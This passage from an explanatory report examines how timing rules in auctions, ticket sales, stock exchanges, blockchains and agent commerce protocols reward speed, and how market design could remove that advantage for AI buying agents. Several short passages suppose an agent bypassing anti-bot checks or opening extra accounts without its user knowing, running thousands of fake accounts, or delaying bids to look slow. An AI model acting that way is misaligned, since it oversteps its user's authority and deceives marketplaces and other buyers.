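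A later study supports disappointment as the cause. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2022), in *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit*, looked at auctions that another buyer could end at once by paying a fixed price. When a newcomer lost the lead this way, each extra day they had led made them six percentage points more likely to leave eBay.

### eBay changes its mind

After more than two decades of sniping, eBay has begun to give up the fixed close. Morton, in *Say Goodbye To Sniping?*, reports that it extended all auctions in Australia from 17 August 2026. Any bid in the final minute resets the clock to 60 seconds, and the auction ends when a full minute passes without a bid. eBay told sellers that its pilot had brought stronger bidding and, in many cases, higher prices for sought-after items, but its announcement gave no figures. In the United States, the rule was still a test in some categories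 that month, according to Steiner (2026), in *Is eBay Extended Bidding Bad for Buyers?*

A professional buyer who commented on Steiner's article had between 125 and 225 snipes pending at any time and feared that extending auctions would make this impossible. Some bidders also have innocent reasons to bid late. A shopper who wants one of three identical cameras can't safely enter a maximum bid in all three auctions, because each bid is binding and more than one might win. Waiting lets the shopper see how one auction ends before bidding in the next.

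Sniping services have started to adapt. One of them, eSnipe, now places bids within each extension, according to cllct's *eBay's extended bidding test draws mixed reviews from card buyers, sellers, snipers*. But a rival can answer each of those bids, so the service no longer gains by surprise and mainly saves its user from monitoring the auction.

The longer the extension, the less speed matters. The fast agent described earlier replies in six seconds and could answer a bid within eBay's one-minute window. The slow one takes 251 seconds, so it would miss that window but would have had time under Amazon's ten-minute rule. The slow agent's owner can easily avoid this problem by having the agent work out its maximum beforehand and enter it as a proxy bid. eBay's server then places the bids, and the agent never has to reply.

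### When the first request wins

An auction lets the price rise until enough people drop out. A concert promoter who sells tickets at a fixed price below their market value has to choose buyers another way, usually by order of arrival. Suppose 1,000 tickets cost $100 each and fans would pay $180 each on a resale site. Anyone who buys them all can make $80,000. A person needs perhaps a minute to choose seats and type in a card number, while a bot can do it in under a second.

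Even without bots, there is an $80 gap between the $100 the promoter charges for a ticket and the $180 fans will pay. A bot shifts that gain from the fans who would have been lucky enough to buy at $100 to the broker with the fastest software, who resells the ticket for $180 while the promoter still gets $100. Other brokers then have reason to buy faster software, as trading firms do.

Restaurant reservations are an extreme case because most of them are free, so the whole resale price is profit. Scarce products are also resold for profit. In *Zelda Switch 2 Scalpers Flood eBay With Impossible Delivery Estimates*, Morton (2026) found resellers advertising a games console at steep markups weeks before its release. People can advertise this way without bots, but bots help them get the stock.

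Charging $180 or holding an auction would remove the profit, but many performers and restaurants would rather not reserve their seats for whoever can pay the most. If the price has to stay low, the seller can only change how it chooses among the people willing to pay it.

### Lotteries, waiting rooms and fake fans

A lottery removes the advantage of arriving first because fans register over several days and the promoter draws the winners at random. A waiting room has a similar effect on the day of the sale by giving everyone who arrives before the opening a random place in the queue. A bot that connects a millisecond after the sale opens therefore has no advantage over a person who joined the waiting room ten minutes earlier.

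Both methods reward making more entries instead of being faster. Suppose 10,000 fans enter a draw for the 1,000 tickets, each with one entry for one ticket. If a broker adds 10,000 fake accounts, it can expect to win about 500 tickets, worth $40,000 more than their price, and every real fan's chance falls from 10% to 5%. If each account costs $2, the broker makes $20,000, the most it could make with any number of accounts. But if each account costs $8 or more, even one fake entry loses money.

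A lottery therefore needs some way to make it hard for one person to enter under many identities, such as requiring a verified phone number, a payment card or a long purchase history. A limit of a few tickets per customer has the same weakness. It holds back a fast buyer with one account, but someone with a thousand accounts can get around it.

Such checks can also fail when demand is high. For its November 2022 sale of Taylor Swift tour tickets, Ticketmaster required fans to register and used access codes and a waiting room. The company said its site still received 3.5 billion requests, from bots and from fans without codes, and many people with codes waited for hours.

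Tickets that carry the buyer's name, with an identity check at the door, go further because they have no resale value. They also stop a fan who falls ill from giving a ticket to a friend, unless the promoter runs an exchange where people can return tickets at the original price.

### What the BOTS Act bans

The main US law against ticket bots, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, bans people from bypassing the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or the order of its queue. It also bans them from selling tickets obtained this way if they took part in the bypassing or should have known about it. The Act doesn't prohibit fast software itself. It covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't apply to games consoles or restaurant reservations.

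The law did very little in its first four years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement with the states, brought its first cases under it in January 2021, against three New York brokers. The penalties came to about $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

Enforcement picked up after a presidential order in March 2025 told the FTC to apply the law rigorously. That August, the agency sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker. It alleged that the company had bought nearly 380,000 tickets in 14 months for about $57 million and resold many of them for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, the company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273. That averages fewer than six per account, so Ticketmaster could have enforced its limit on every account without stopping the purchases.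 The company denied using bots, but the law's wording covers anyone who gets around the controls, with or without bots.

A month later, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. They alleged that the companies knowingly let brokers exceed the limits because Ticketmaster also earns fees when brokers resell. According to the complaint, an internal review had found five brokers with 6,345 accounts between them. The companies dispute the claims. If the allegations are right, better detection would not have solved the problem, because Ticketmaster had a financial reason not to act on what it found.

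Since February 2025, New York State has barred websites from listing a restaurant's reservations without the restaurant's agreement. The law targets the websites where resellers make their profit and doesn't require anyone to prove how resellers got the reservations.

The BOTS Act does not forbid a personal agent from buying two tickets for its own user, within the purchase limit and through the normal queue. It would become a problem if the agent solved a test meant to keep software out, or opened a second account because the first had reached its limit. An agent told only to "get the tickets" could do either without its user knowing.

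### One bicycle under four rules

The seller could use any of these rules for her bicycle, and the same software would behave differently under each:

| How she sells it | What the student's agent should do | What a reseller's software would do |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to the first taker | Buy within milliseconds | The same, for every underpriced bicycle |
| Auction with a fixed close | Enter $260 in the last seconds | Bid late, up to its resale value |
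| Auction that extends after late bids | Enter $260 at any time | Bid at any time, up to its resale value |
| $200, with a draw among everyone who applies | Apply once, at any time | Apply under many names |

The student needs a very fast agent under the first rule. The second rule, a fixed close, requires only good timing, which a cheap program can manage, so paying for faster inference gives little advantage. Under an extension or a draw, a slow agent can do as well as a fast one if it decides in time.

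People can enter the draw many times through fake accounts, and AI agents could make this worse. Each fake account used to need an email address, a phone number and some attention from a person. An agent can now manage thousands of accounts, write a different message from each and answer follow-up questions. A marketplace that stops rewarding speed will therefore need to know how many people its agents represent.

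## Which timing rules remove the reward for being first?

A buyer's agent can remove most of the reward for speed by waiting briefly before it chooses. Suppose the student's agent asks three repair shops to overhaul his bicycle, which would cost each shop $70. The first shop quotes $104 after 0.4 seconds, the second $96 after 1.1 seconds and the third $88 after 6 seconds. An agent with a first-proposal bias pays $104, while one that collects quotes for ten seconds and takes the lowest pays $88.

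The waiting time also determines what the slowest shop would gain by speeding up:

| When the agent chooses | Price paid | Slowest shop's profit now | Its profit if it replied in 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first quote | $104 | $0 | $18 |
| After 1 second | $104 | $0 | $18 |
| After 5 seconds | $96 | $0 | $18 |
| After 10 seconds | $88 | $18 | $18 |

If the agent takes the first quote, the slowest shop gains $18 by becoming the fastest. It could then also raise its price, so being first is worth as much as $40 if the student would pay up to $110. Cutting its reply time from 6 seconds to half a second would gain the shop nothing, because it would still come second. With a ten-second window, the shop has no reason to speed up, and the other two shops can win only by quoting less than $88.

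The shorter windows still reward speed, because sellers must reply before the window closes. The agent has to keep the window open for as long as serious sellers need, and it may not know in advance how long that is. The slow reasoning agent described earlier takes 251 seconds per reply and would miss every window in the table.

### The race at the window's edge

If a window opens when the student sends his request, every shop has the same ten seconds to quote. Suppose the marketplace instead closes a window every ten seconds by the clock, for all its customers at once. The student's request can then arrive at any point in a window, and he buys at the first close that has a quote.

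| Time left when the request arrives | Chance | Quotes in time | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.4 seconds | 4% | None, so all three enter the next window | $88 |
| 0.4 to 1.1 seconds | 7% | $104 | $104 |
| 1.1 to 6 seconds | 49% | $104 and $96 | $96 |
| Over 6 seconds | 40% | All three | $88 |

The student pays $93.04 on average. The slowest shop gets the job 44% of the time and earns an average of $7.92 per request. Replying one second faster would raise its chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, which is worth $1.80 per request. If the windows lasted a minute, replying one second faster would be worth 30 cents.

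*Libra* (2019), a paper on matching orders fairly at exchanges, gives a general formula for two traders chasing the same opportunity. If one is d seconds slower and each window lasts L seconds, both land in the same window with probability (L − d)/L. They then have equal chances, so the slower one wins with probability

½ × (L − d)/L

A trader who is one millisecond slower wins 25% of the time with two-millisecond windows and 33% of the time with three-millisecond windows. The win rate gets closer to 50% as windows get longer, but never reaches it.

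Even when the window opens with the request, a fixed close can start a race among sellers who need nearly all the time. If the window closes at 10 seconds and a shop needs 10.01 seconds to make an $18 profit, saving two hundredths of a second gains it the whole $18. If the window closes at a random moment between 8 and 12 seconds, the same saving is worth about 9 cents on average. A random close spreads the reward for speed over a longer stretch of time without removing it. Saving a full second is still worth $4.50 on average, and a shop that needs nine seconds now misses a quarter of the windows.

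### Sealed offers

If the shops can see each other's quotes, the ten-second window becomes an auction with a fixed close, and faster shops again have an advantage at the end. The first shop needs only 0.4 seconds to reply, so it can wait until 9.5 seconds have passed, see the $88 quote and offer $87. The slowest shop has no time to respond. The student saves a dollar this time, but shops that expect to lose this way have less reason to quote.

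With sealed offers, the marketplace hides every quote until the window closes and then opens them together, so a shop learns nothing by waiting. A shop could still pose as a customer to get its rivals' quotes, or the student's agent could pass the $88 figure to another shop. To stop leaks from the marketplace itself, each seller could submit an encrypted price and supply the key after the close. A seller who regretted its price might then withhold the key, so the marketplace would also need to take a deposit.

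Sealing the offers also affects what sellers quote. If the slowest shop guesses that the next-best quote will be $96, it will ask for $95 rather than $88. The marketplace could instead choose the shop with the lowest quote but pay it the second-lowest, much as eBay does. Aldridge traces this solution to William Vickrey. A shop's quote would then decide only whether it won, so each shop would do best to quote its true cost of $70, and the student would pay $70. This would fail if the shops colluded or if one owner ran all three.

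### Lots between equal offers

When two sealed offers are equal, the marketplace can draw lots or, if the goods are divisible, share them in proportion to the size of each order. Traders can game proportional sharing by exaggerating their orders. A trader who wants 10 units can ask for 100, but risks getting all 100. Traders can also game a draw by entering under many names.

Buyers can also avoid a tie by offering more. Suppose the student would pay up to $260 for the used bicycle, a rival would pay up to $250, and both offer $230. A draw gives the student an even chance of gaining $30, worth $15 on average. If he offers $231 and the rival stays at $230, he gains $29 for certain. The rival can reason the same way, and if each knows the other's limit, the price rises to about $250. The seller then gets most of what the faster buyer would have gained under time priority. A slower buyer has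 a fair chance of getting the bicycle but won't necessarily pay less for it.

### Batch auctions on stock exchanges

Cramton and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions to end the race to trade first. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then trades them all at one price. For example, if buyers want 20 shares at $10.00 and 50 more at $9.99, while sellers offer 50 at $10.00 and 50 at $10.01, then 20 shares trade at $10.00. The exchange divides those 20 among the sellers at $10.00, regardless of who arrived first.

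This protects Q, the firm whose quote went out of date in the earlier example, in two ways. When news makes the share worth $100.10, Q has until the end of the interval to withdraw its offer at $100.01. If it fails to do so, five snipers bid for the same 100 shares in one auction and push the price up to about $100.10, so Q sells its shares for about what they are worth.

A faster firm keeps its advantage only if the news arrives just before an interval closes. In London, the usual winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. With intervals of a tenth of a second, a lead that small would matter in at most one race in 10,000.

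*Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2020) tested the proposal on people in a laboratory. Participants sniped less, spent less on speed and paid less to trade under batch auctions than under continuous trading. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites a study of Germany's continuous electricity market, based on real data. That study concluded that batching would reduce the amount traded but lower trading costs and make prices more accurate.

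### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The largest real test came from Taiwan's stock exchange, which matched orders every five seconds until 23 March 2020, then switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest companies with similar ones in South Korea, which had a similar early experience of the pandemic. The main comparison left out February to April 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets most.

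| Measure | Change after the switch |
|---|---|
| Quoting firms' losses when prices move against them | +36.4% |
| What quoting firms keep after those losses | −10.9% |
| Gap between the best buying and selling prices | +13.3% |
| Cost of trading immediately | +5.1% |

Cramton and colleagues' model predicts this rise in losses. Costs rose much less than losses because quoting firms accepted a smaller margin. They may have done so because they could now adjust their holdings at any moment. Among the less-traded of the 100 companies, the smaller margin cancelled out the rise in losses. Measures of price accuracy gave mixed results.

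Trading volume also rose, probably in part because each sniped quote counts as a trade. Exchanges earn money from volume, so Indriawan and colleagues suggest that an exchange may prefer continuous trading even when it costs investors more.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about costs. Using Hong Kong for comparison, it found that spreads narrowed after the switch. Citadel Securities is a major trading firm with an interest in continuous markets, but the different comparison could also explain the result. The study mentioned earlier that found benefits for small and medium-sized companies is easier to reconcile with Indriawan and colleagues' findings, because their sample contained only the largest companies. Together, the two studies suggest that batching is most useful for busy shares, where there is more sniping,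 and may harm thinly traded ones.

Taiwan's experience with five-second intervals is weak evidence about much shorter ones, such as a tenth of a second, partly because shortening the interval had helped before. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market worked better overall after the exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took the orders from a continuous market and matched them once a second instead, which produced nearly the same trades and prices. Matching them once a minute made price crashes much less severe. This method can't capture how traders would change their orders to suit the new rule.

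### What waiting costs

Du and Zhu (2017), whose model Aldridge summarises, calculated how often a market should hold auctions. If news arrives on a schedule, auctions should be exactly as frequent as the news. If news arrives unpredictably, they should be far more frequent, because anyone who learns something just after an auction has to wait for the next one. This is a strong argument against long intervals but a weaker one against very short ones, because an exchange that held an auction every tenth of a second would hold 600 a minute, and the average large London share had about one race a minute.

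Aldridge's *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) identifies two costs of batching. Even the most urgent traders wait an average of half the interval between auctions, and they can't be sure of trading when the auction takes place. In a simulation with 20,000 traders, an ordinary exchange produced 52% more total benefit than batch auctions, and a dark pool, which hides orders until they trade, produced the most. Aldridge considers the result a refinement of the case for batching, not a refutation. Aldridge is also affiliated with a company developing a design similar to the dark pool.

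European exchanges run very short auctions alongside continuous trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed them because their share of trading rose from 0.5% to 2.4% between January and August 2018, after new rules suspended dark trading in many shares. ESMA's *Final Report Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019) accepted that a tenth of a second is long enough for other traders' software to take part. ESMA was more concerned about auctions whose orders copied a price from another market, and doubted that these auctions were setting prices at all. Some respondents reported that 99.9% of orders copied a price this way, and that 80% traded halfway between the best buying and selling prices on the other market.

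These auctions have kept growing, and ESMA's *Call for Evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) puts their share of turnover at 7.9% in the last quarter of 2025. ESMA's SMSG (2026), a stakeholder group that advises the regulator, thinks they may have grown partly because each auction lasts for a random time, which removes the advantage of the fastest traders.

An auction for a listed share can take its price from the continuous market, but a used bicycle has no such price, so a window for bicycles is useful only if it attracts several real offers. News about one bicycle rarely arrives within ten seconds, though, so Du and Zhu's argument for frequent trading applies only weakly to bicycles.

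### Delays for everyone, or only for some

Another approach is to delay messages instead of collecting them. An equal delay for everyone doesn't change who wins a race, because messages that all wait 350 microseconds still arrive in the same order.

The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by that amount but doesn't delay its own price updates. Some orders on IEX automatically follow the best prices at other exchanges. When those prices change, IEX can update the orders before a sniper's message gets through the delay. Fixed-price quotes don't get this protection, because their owners' cancellations are delayed too.

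*Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2019) studied what happened when IEX, which intentionally delays access to its market, became a full exchange in 2016. It found no sign that the delay harmed the wider market, and some signs of improvement. This is reassuring about one small exchange with a delay, but it doesn't show what would happen if every exchange had one.

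A one-sided delay goes further by delaying anyone accepting a quote but letting the quote's owner cancel at once. Suppose the hotel from the earlier example needs six seconds to reprice its rooms after a storm grounds all flights. If the booking site delayed every booking by ten seconds, resellers could no longer get rooms at the old price, and the hotel would no longer have to charge its ordinary guests $5 extra.

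The hotel could abuse the delay if it could see the waiting bookings. It might advertise a cheap room, watch for a guest to accept, then cancel and raise the price. The site would have to hide bookings from the hotel until the ten seconds had passed. Even that might not be enough, because the hotel could see the same traveller's agent booking a flight elsewhere and guess that a room booking was coming.

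Canada's Alpha exchange introduced a one-sided delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that the delay protected firms quoting on Alpha but raised trading costs across the market. Those firms could see a large order trading on other exchanges and cancel their quotes before the rest of it reached Alpha. In 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected a one-sided delay of four milliseconds proposed by the exchange operator Cboe, because Cboe had not shown that the delay would treat traders fairly.

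A marketplace could also compensate slow participants without making anyone wait. Alqithami (2026), in *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks*, proposes this for auctions of satellite and network capacity, where some bidders are much further away than others. The auction ranks bids by

bid × exp(−λ × spare time)

where spare time is how far ahead of the deadline the bid could arrive, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.001 per millisecond, a $100 bid with 50 milliseconds to spare scores 95.1. A $97 bid with 10 milliseconds to spare scores 96.0 and wins. In simulations of satellite and internet networks, the method removed the advantage of being close and still achieved about 99.6% of the best possible total value.

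Bidders have reason to bid honestly only if a trusted system measures the delays and bidders can't change them. That is plausible when the delay comes from the distance to a satellite, but much less so for AI agents, whose delay comes mostly from reasoning that their owners choose to pay for. An agent could also wait before bidding to look slow.

### Holding an offer without accepting it

An agent can also respond to offers as they arrive, as long as it doesn't commit. Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, devised a procedure for this called deferred acceptance. With sellers making the offers, it works as follows:

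1. Each seller makes an offer to the buyer it would most like to serve.
2. Each buyer holds the best offer received so far and rejects the others.
3. Each rejected seller makes an offer to its next choice. A buyer who prefers a new offer holds that one and releases the old one.
4. When no rejected seller wants to make another offer, the held offers become final.

In the repair example, the student's agent holds the $104 quote at 0.4 seconds, switches to the $96 quote at 1.1 seconds, and switches to the $88 quote at 6 seconds. Each shop it drops can immediately offer its time to someone else.

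Suppose two shops each have one free slot, and both would rather serve the student than his neighbour. The student prefers the second shop, and the neighbour would accept either. If the first shop's offer arrives sooner and the student's agent accepts it at once, the second shop has to take the neighbour, even though that shop and the student preferred each other. Under deferred acceptance, the student's agent releases the first shop when the second shop's offer arrives, and the first shop then serves the neighbour.

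Gale and Shapley proved that deferred acceptance always produces a stable result, meaning that no buyer and seller would both prefer each other to the partners they got. If nobody is indifferent between two partners, the order in which offers arrive doesn't affect the result, so an early offer has no advantage. The side that makes the offers gets its best stable result and has no reason to misstate its preferences. The side that receives them can sometimes do better by rejecting an offer it would otherwise keep, because the rejected seller may turn to another buyer and displace a rival, who then makes the first buyer a better offer.

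### What job markets teach about expiring offers

Deferred acceptance works only if the market has time to finish it. Roth and Xing (1997), in *Turnaround Time and Bottlenecks in Market Clearing*, studied how American clinical psychologists used to find internships. Programmes made offers by telephone on a single day, from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m., and applicants could hold an offer while they waited for a better one. In principle this was deferred acceptance, but seven hours was not long enough to make all the calls.

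Roth and Xing watched one programme fill five places. It first called the applicants it had ranked 1, 2, 3, 5 and 12, because numbers 3, 5 and 12 had indicated they would accept immediately. The programme feared that an applicant would hold an offer for hours and then reject it, by which time the other good candidates would be gone. Applicants were free to wait, but promising to accept immediately improved their chance of an offer. In 1999, the profession moved to a central system in which both sides submit rankings and a computer works through the offers.

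AI agents could run into the same bottleneck. A chain of 30 offers and rejections would take three minutes at 6 seconds per reply but about two hours at 251 seconds. The agents could avoid this by giving the marketplace their rankings and limits in advance.

Other employers pressure applicants with offers that expire almost at once. *The New Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (Avery, Jolls and colleagues, 2007) reports that while one applicant was on a 35-minute flight to an interview, a judge left a voicemail making an offer, a second urging a quick reply and a third withdrawing the offer.

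A repair shop could do the same. Suppose the student's agent plans to wait ten seconds, but the $96 shop's quote expires after two. The agent expects the third quote to be about $100, so it sensibly takes the $96 and never sees the third quote, which is $88.

In *Market Culture*, Niederle and Roth (2009) tested two remedies for early hiring in a laboratory market where applicants' quality became clear only over time. When firms could make offers that expired immediately and acceptances were binding, many hired too early and ended up with poor matches. Matches came later and were better when the rules banned such offers, or allowed them but let applicants withdraw from an early acceptance for a small fee. When applicants could withdraw, firms had little to gain from rushing them to accept.

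American graduate schools let students who accept an offer of funding before 15 April withdraw until that date. When American hospitals revived a central match for trainee gastroenterologists in 2006, they also let applicants withdraw from positions they had accepted before the match.

With the same right to cancel for a fee, the student's agent could accept the $96 quote at 1.1 seconds and switch to the $88 shop at 6 seconds. Without a fee, an agent might reserve slots at twenty shops and keep one. A $2 fee would discourage that and still make the switch worthwhile, since switching saves $8. A $10 fee would exceed that saving, so the student would stay with the $96 shop and expiring quotes would be profitable again.

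### What equal timing leaves unequal

None of these rules makes a weak agent reason better. In Project Deal, Anthropic's software called on agents in random order, and those running on the stronger model still got better prices.

In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), sellers made sealed, simultaneous offers, so replying sooner brought no advantage. A language model competed with three simple pricing programs to sell products to 24 simulated customers over about 79 rounds, and had to infer what each customer wanted from which offers won. Profits still ranged from $266 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning to $2,976 for Claude Opus 4.6 at very high effort. Even the best result was less than a third of what a seller with perfect knowledge could have earned.

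Ahmed and colleagues and Anthropic each used a single timing rule throughout, so neither experiment measures how much a window or a random order helps slower agents. A direct test would run the same agents once with immediate acceptance and again with a window, then compare prices and how much sellers gain from replying faster.

A faster model also keeps an advantage inside a window, because it can do more reasoning in the same time. A longer window gives both agents more time to reason, and whether it narrows the gap between them depends on how quickly the benefits of extra reasoning shrink. In Ahmed and colleagues' market, GPT-5.4 earned $266 with no reasoning, $821 at medium effort and $1,936 at high effort, so it was still benefiting a lot from more reasoning. Opus 4.6 earned $2,769 with reasoning off, only 7% less than its best result.

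## Who would set and enforce timing rules for negotiating agents?

A timing rule needs a clock that everyone accepts. Suppose the student's agent gives the three repair shops ten seconds to quote. The cheapest shop sends its $88 quote at 9.8 seconds by its own clock, but the agent's clock shows 10.1 seconds when the quote arrives. The gap could come from network delay, unsynchronized clocks, or the shop setting its clock back. Whoever chooses the clock decides whether the quote counts, and so whether the student pays $88 or $96.

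### Whose clock counts?

Stock exchanges have this problem on a much smaller scale. EU rules require high-frequency trading firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time. That is ten to twenty times the usual winning margin when firms race to trade in London, so two firms' own timestamps often couldn't show which of them acted first. The exchange avoids this problem by recording only when messages reach its own computers.

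A marketplace could do the same, but controlling the only clock would give it a lot of power. It could hold back the $88 quote until the window had closed, or let a favoured shop in late. Signed receipts would help detect some of this. The marketplace would number and sign each quote on arrival, then publish the full list of numbers at the close. A shop whose receipt number was missing from the list could prove that the marketplace had dropped its quote. Receipts wouldn't reveal a delay before the marketplace stamped the quote, though an auditor could look for one by sending similar quotes under different names and comparing how long the receipts took.

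### When the order is for sale

Blockchains show what can happen when whoever sets the order of transactions can also profit from it. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share. On Ethereum, one of the largest, new transactions usually wait in a public pool. Aldridge explains that every 12 seconds, a specialist called a block builder chooses which ones to add to the record and in what order.

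The order affects prices because many traders on Ethereum buy from an automated pool instead of from each other. A common type of pool holds two assets and sets its price by keeping their product constant:

tokens in the pool × dollars in the pool = constant

Take a pool of 1,000 tokens and $100,000, where a token costs about $100. A user sends an order to spend $1,000. The builder sees it, spends $10,000 on tokens first, lets the user's order go through at the higher price, and then sells its tokens back. Ignoring fees, the results are:

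| Order of trades | Tokens the user gets | User's average price | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User only | 9.90 | $101.00 | – |
| Builder buys, user buys, builder sells | 8.19 | $122.10 | $174 |

This is a sandwich attack. The builder doesn't need fast equipment, because it reads the user's order before deciding where to put it. The user can limit the damage by refusing to pay more than, say, 1% above the current price, but then ordinary market movements may cause the order to fail.

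*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian and colleagues, 2020) described an earlier form of the problem. At that time, computers called miners set the order of transactions and usually put those with the highest fees first. When several trading bots spotted the same opportunity, they kept raising their fees to get ahead of one another, which turned the race to arrive first into an auction for priority. If first place is worth $174, competing bots will bid close to $174 for it. *Flash Boys 2.0* also warned that if an old block contained enough profit, miners might earn more by rewriting the record than by extending it.

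Paying for priority wastes less than racing because the money goes to whoever sets the order instead of into cables and microwave links. But the user still pays $122.10 a token, and that party now has a reason to keep such opportunities available.

Aldridge notes that Ethereum's 12-second blocks resemble the batch auctions economists proposed to stop traders from profiting by moving first. But trades within a block execute one after another at different prices, and the builder can see the orders and add its own. A repair marketplace would have the same defect if it collected quotes for ten seconds and let its own shop read them before quoting.

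### Hidden offers, majority votes and paid fast lanes

One remedy is to fix the order of the offers before anyone can read them. In a commit-and-reveal scheme, each agent first sends a digital fingerprint of its offer, which reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change. The agent sends the offer after the marketplace has fixed the order. This prevents a sandwich attack aimed at a particular offer, but it takes an extra round of messages and, like encrypted quotes, relies on agents to reveal their offers. Some designs instead split a decryption key among several computers, which can together open the offers without the sender's help. If the operators of enough of those computers colluded, they could open the offers early.

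Another remedy takes the clock away from any single operator. Several servers each record the order in which offers arrive, and the majority decides. This sounds simple, but a majority can contradict itself. Suppose agents A, B and C all offer $230 for the bicycle, and each is closest to a different server:

| Server | Order recorded |
|---|---|
| Tokyo | A, B, C |
| Frankfurt | B, C, A |
| New York | C, A, B |

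The servers in Tokyo and New York received message A before B. Tokyo and Frankfurt received B before C, and Frankfurt and New York received C before A. A majority vote therefore puts A before B, B before C, and C before A, so no message came first. This can happen even if every server reports the order accurately, because messages take different times to reach different places.

*Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus* (Kelkar et al., 2020) handles such cycles by putting all the offers involved into one batch and treating them as simultaneous. The marketplace then needs another way to choose among them, such as drawing lots. A dishonest server can exploit this. Suppose New York had really received A, then C, then B. The majority order would be A, B, C, with C last. By swapping A and C in its report, New York creates the cycle above and gives C a one-in-three chance of getting the bicycle.

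Fair-ordering protocols make the queue harder to tamper with, but agents still benefit from being first in it. With three servers, an agent that reaches two of them first wins, so its owner would pay for computers near two servers instead of one.

A network can also sell the speed advantage openly. Arbitrum, which processes transactions for Ethereum, has auctioned a fast lane since April 2025. Bidders submit sealed bids to control the lane for one minute, and everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds. In the earlier example of a share whose snipers could win $90 an hour, firms would bid up to about that much for such a lane. The exchange would collect the money that six firms had been spending on equipment, but investors would be no better off unless the exchange passed it on to them. A few bidders may also end up controlling the lane. Messias and Torres (2025) found in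 *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* that two bidders had won more than 90% of Arbitrum's auctions.

For a bicycle marketplace, sealed offers and a draw look better than any of these, because a small delay does users little harm and the marketplace has a known, accountable owner. Blockchains need more elaborate protocols mainly because they are designed to work without such an owner.

### What the agent protocols leave open

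Companies have published several specifications for how agents should communicate, shop and pay. If one of them included a timing rule, thousands of marketplaces could adopt it without designing their own.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for general communication between agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now publishes guides to it, A2A standardises a description of each agent, the tasks it performs, the messages it sends and the results it produces. An offer is just the content of a message. Oracle's *A2A Protocol* shows that a client can cancel a task only before it ends. Version 1.0 specifies timestamps to the millisecond, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. Precise timestamps are useful for keeping records, but they don't determine what a seller should do with two offers.

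AP2, specified in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, secures payments by agents. The merchant signs the contents and price of a checkout, and the agent proves that its user authorised the purchase. A user who won't be present can sign a mandate in advance, such as permission to spend up to $110 on an overhaul. AP2 recommends that this mandate expire as soon as the task allows, but makes the expiry field optional. The expiry date should allow time to compare offers, because an overly cautious one could make the agent hurry.

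Under AP2, the agent may not present another mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, which stops it from buying twice. The student's agent could still ask all three repair shops for signed checkouts, compare them, and pay only the $88 shop. But it couldn't pay the $104 shop after 0.4 seconds and then switch freely, because that shop would first have to reject the mandate. AP2 therefore works well when agents wait before accepting, but badly when they accept first and cancel later.

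OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. In the December 2025 version of its *Checkout* specification, an agent can cancel an unfinished checkout to release the stock, which implies that a merchant may hold stock for an agent. But the specification has no expiry field for checkouts and no limit on how many an agent may open. A reseller's software could tie up a shop's stock by opening many checkouts and leaving them unfinished, unless the shop set its own limits.

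The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has broader backing, and its developers include Google, Shopify, Walmart and Amazon. It separates a cart, which has estimated totals, from a checkout, which has final prices. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, a checkout lasts six hours unless the business sets another time, and the agent can normally cancel until the order is complete. A newer draft of that document adds that a cancellation can overlap with a completion, in which case the business's record determines the outcome.

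x402 lets an agent pay for access to a web resource. The server replies to a request with payment terms, the agent signs a payment in a digital currency, and an intermediary settles it on a blockchain before the server delivers. This works better for a data feed, which a thousand agents can buy at once, than for a single concert ticket. Aldridge notes that settling on a blockchain also exposes agents to any ordering problems that blockchain has.

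| Protocol | When an offer or authority expires | How an agent withdraws | Who gets the last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Not defined for offers | Cancels an unfinished task | No rule |
| AP2 | As soon as the task allows (recommended) | Needs a rejection before presenting another mandate | No rule |
| ACP, December 2025 | No expiry field | Cancels an unfinished checkout | No rule; error when stock runs out |
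| UCP | Six hours by default | Cancels before completion | No rule; error when stock runs out |
| x402 | Server limits the time to pay | Leaves before signing | No rule |

In September 2026, Aldridge claimed that agent protocols settle whether an agent can reach a resource, pay for it and identify itself, but not which agent gets it when many want it. Aldridge based this on only three standards, which cover payment (x402), connecting agents to tools, and agents' identities. Aldridge also proposes a matching method to fill the gap, and so has some interest in finding one. But the claim also holds for the checkout rules of ACP and UCP, for AP2, and for what A2A standardises.

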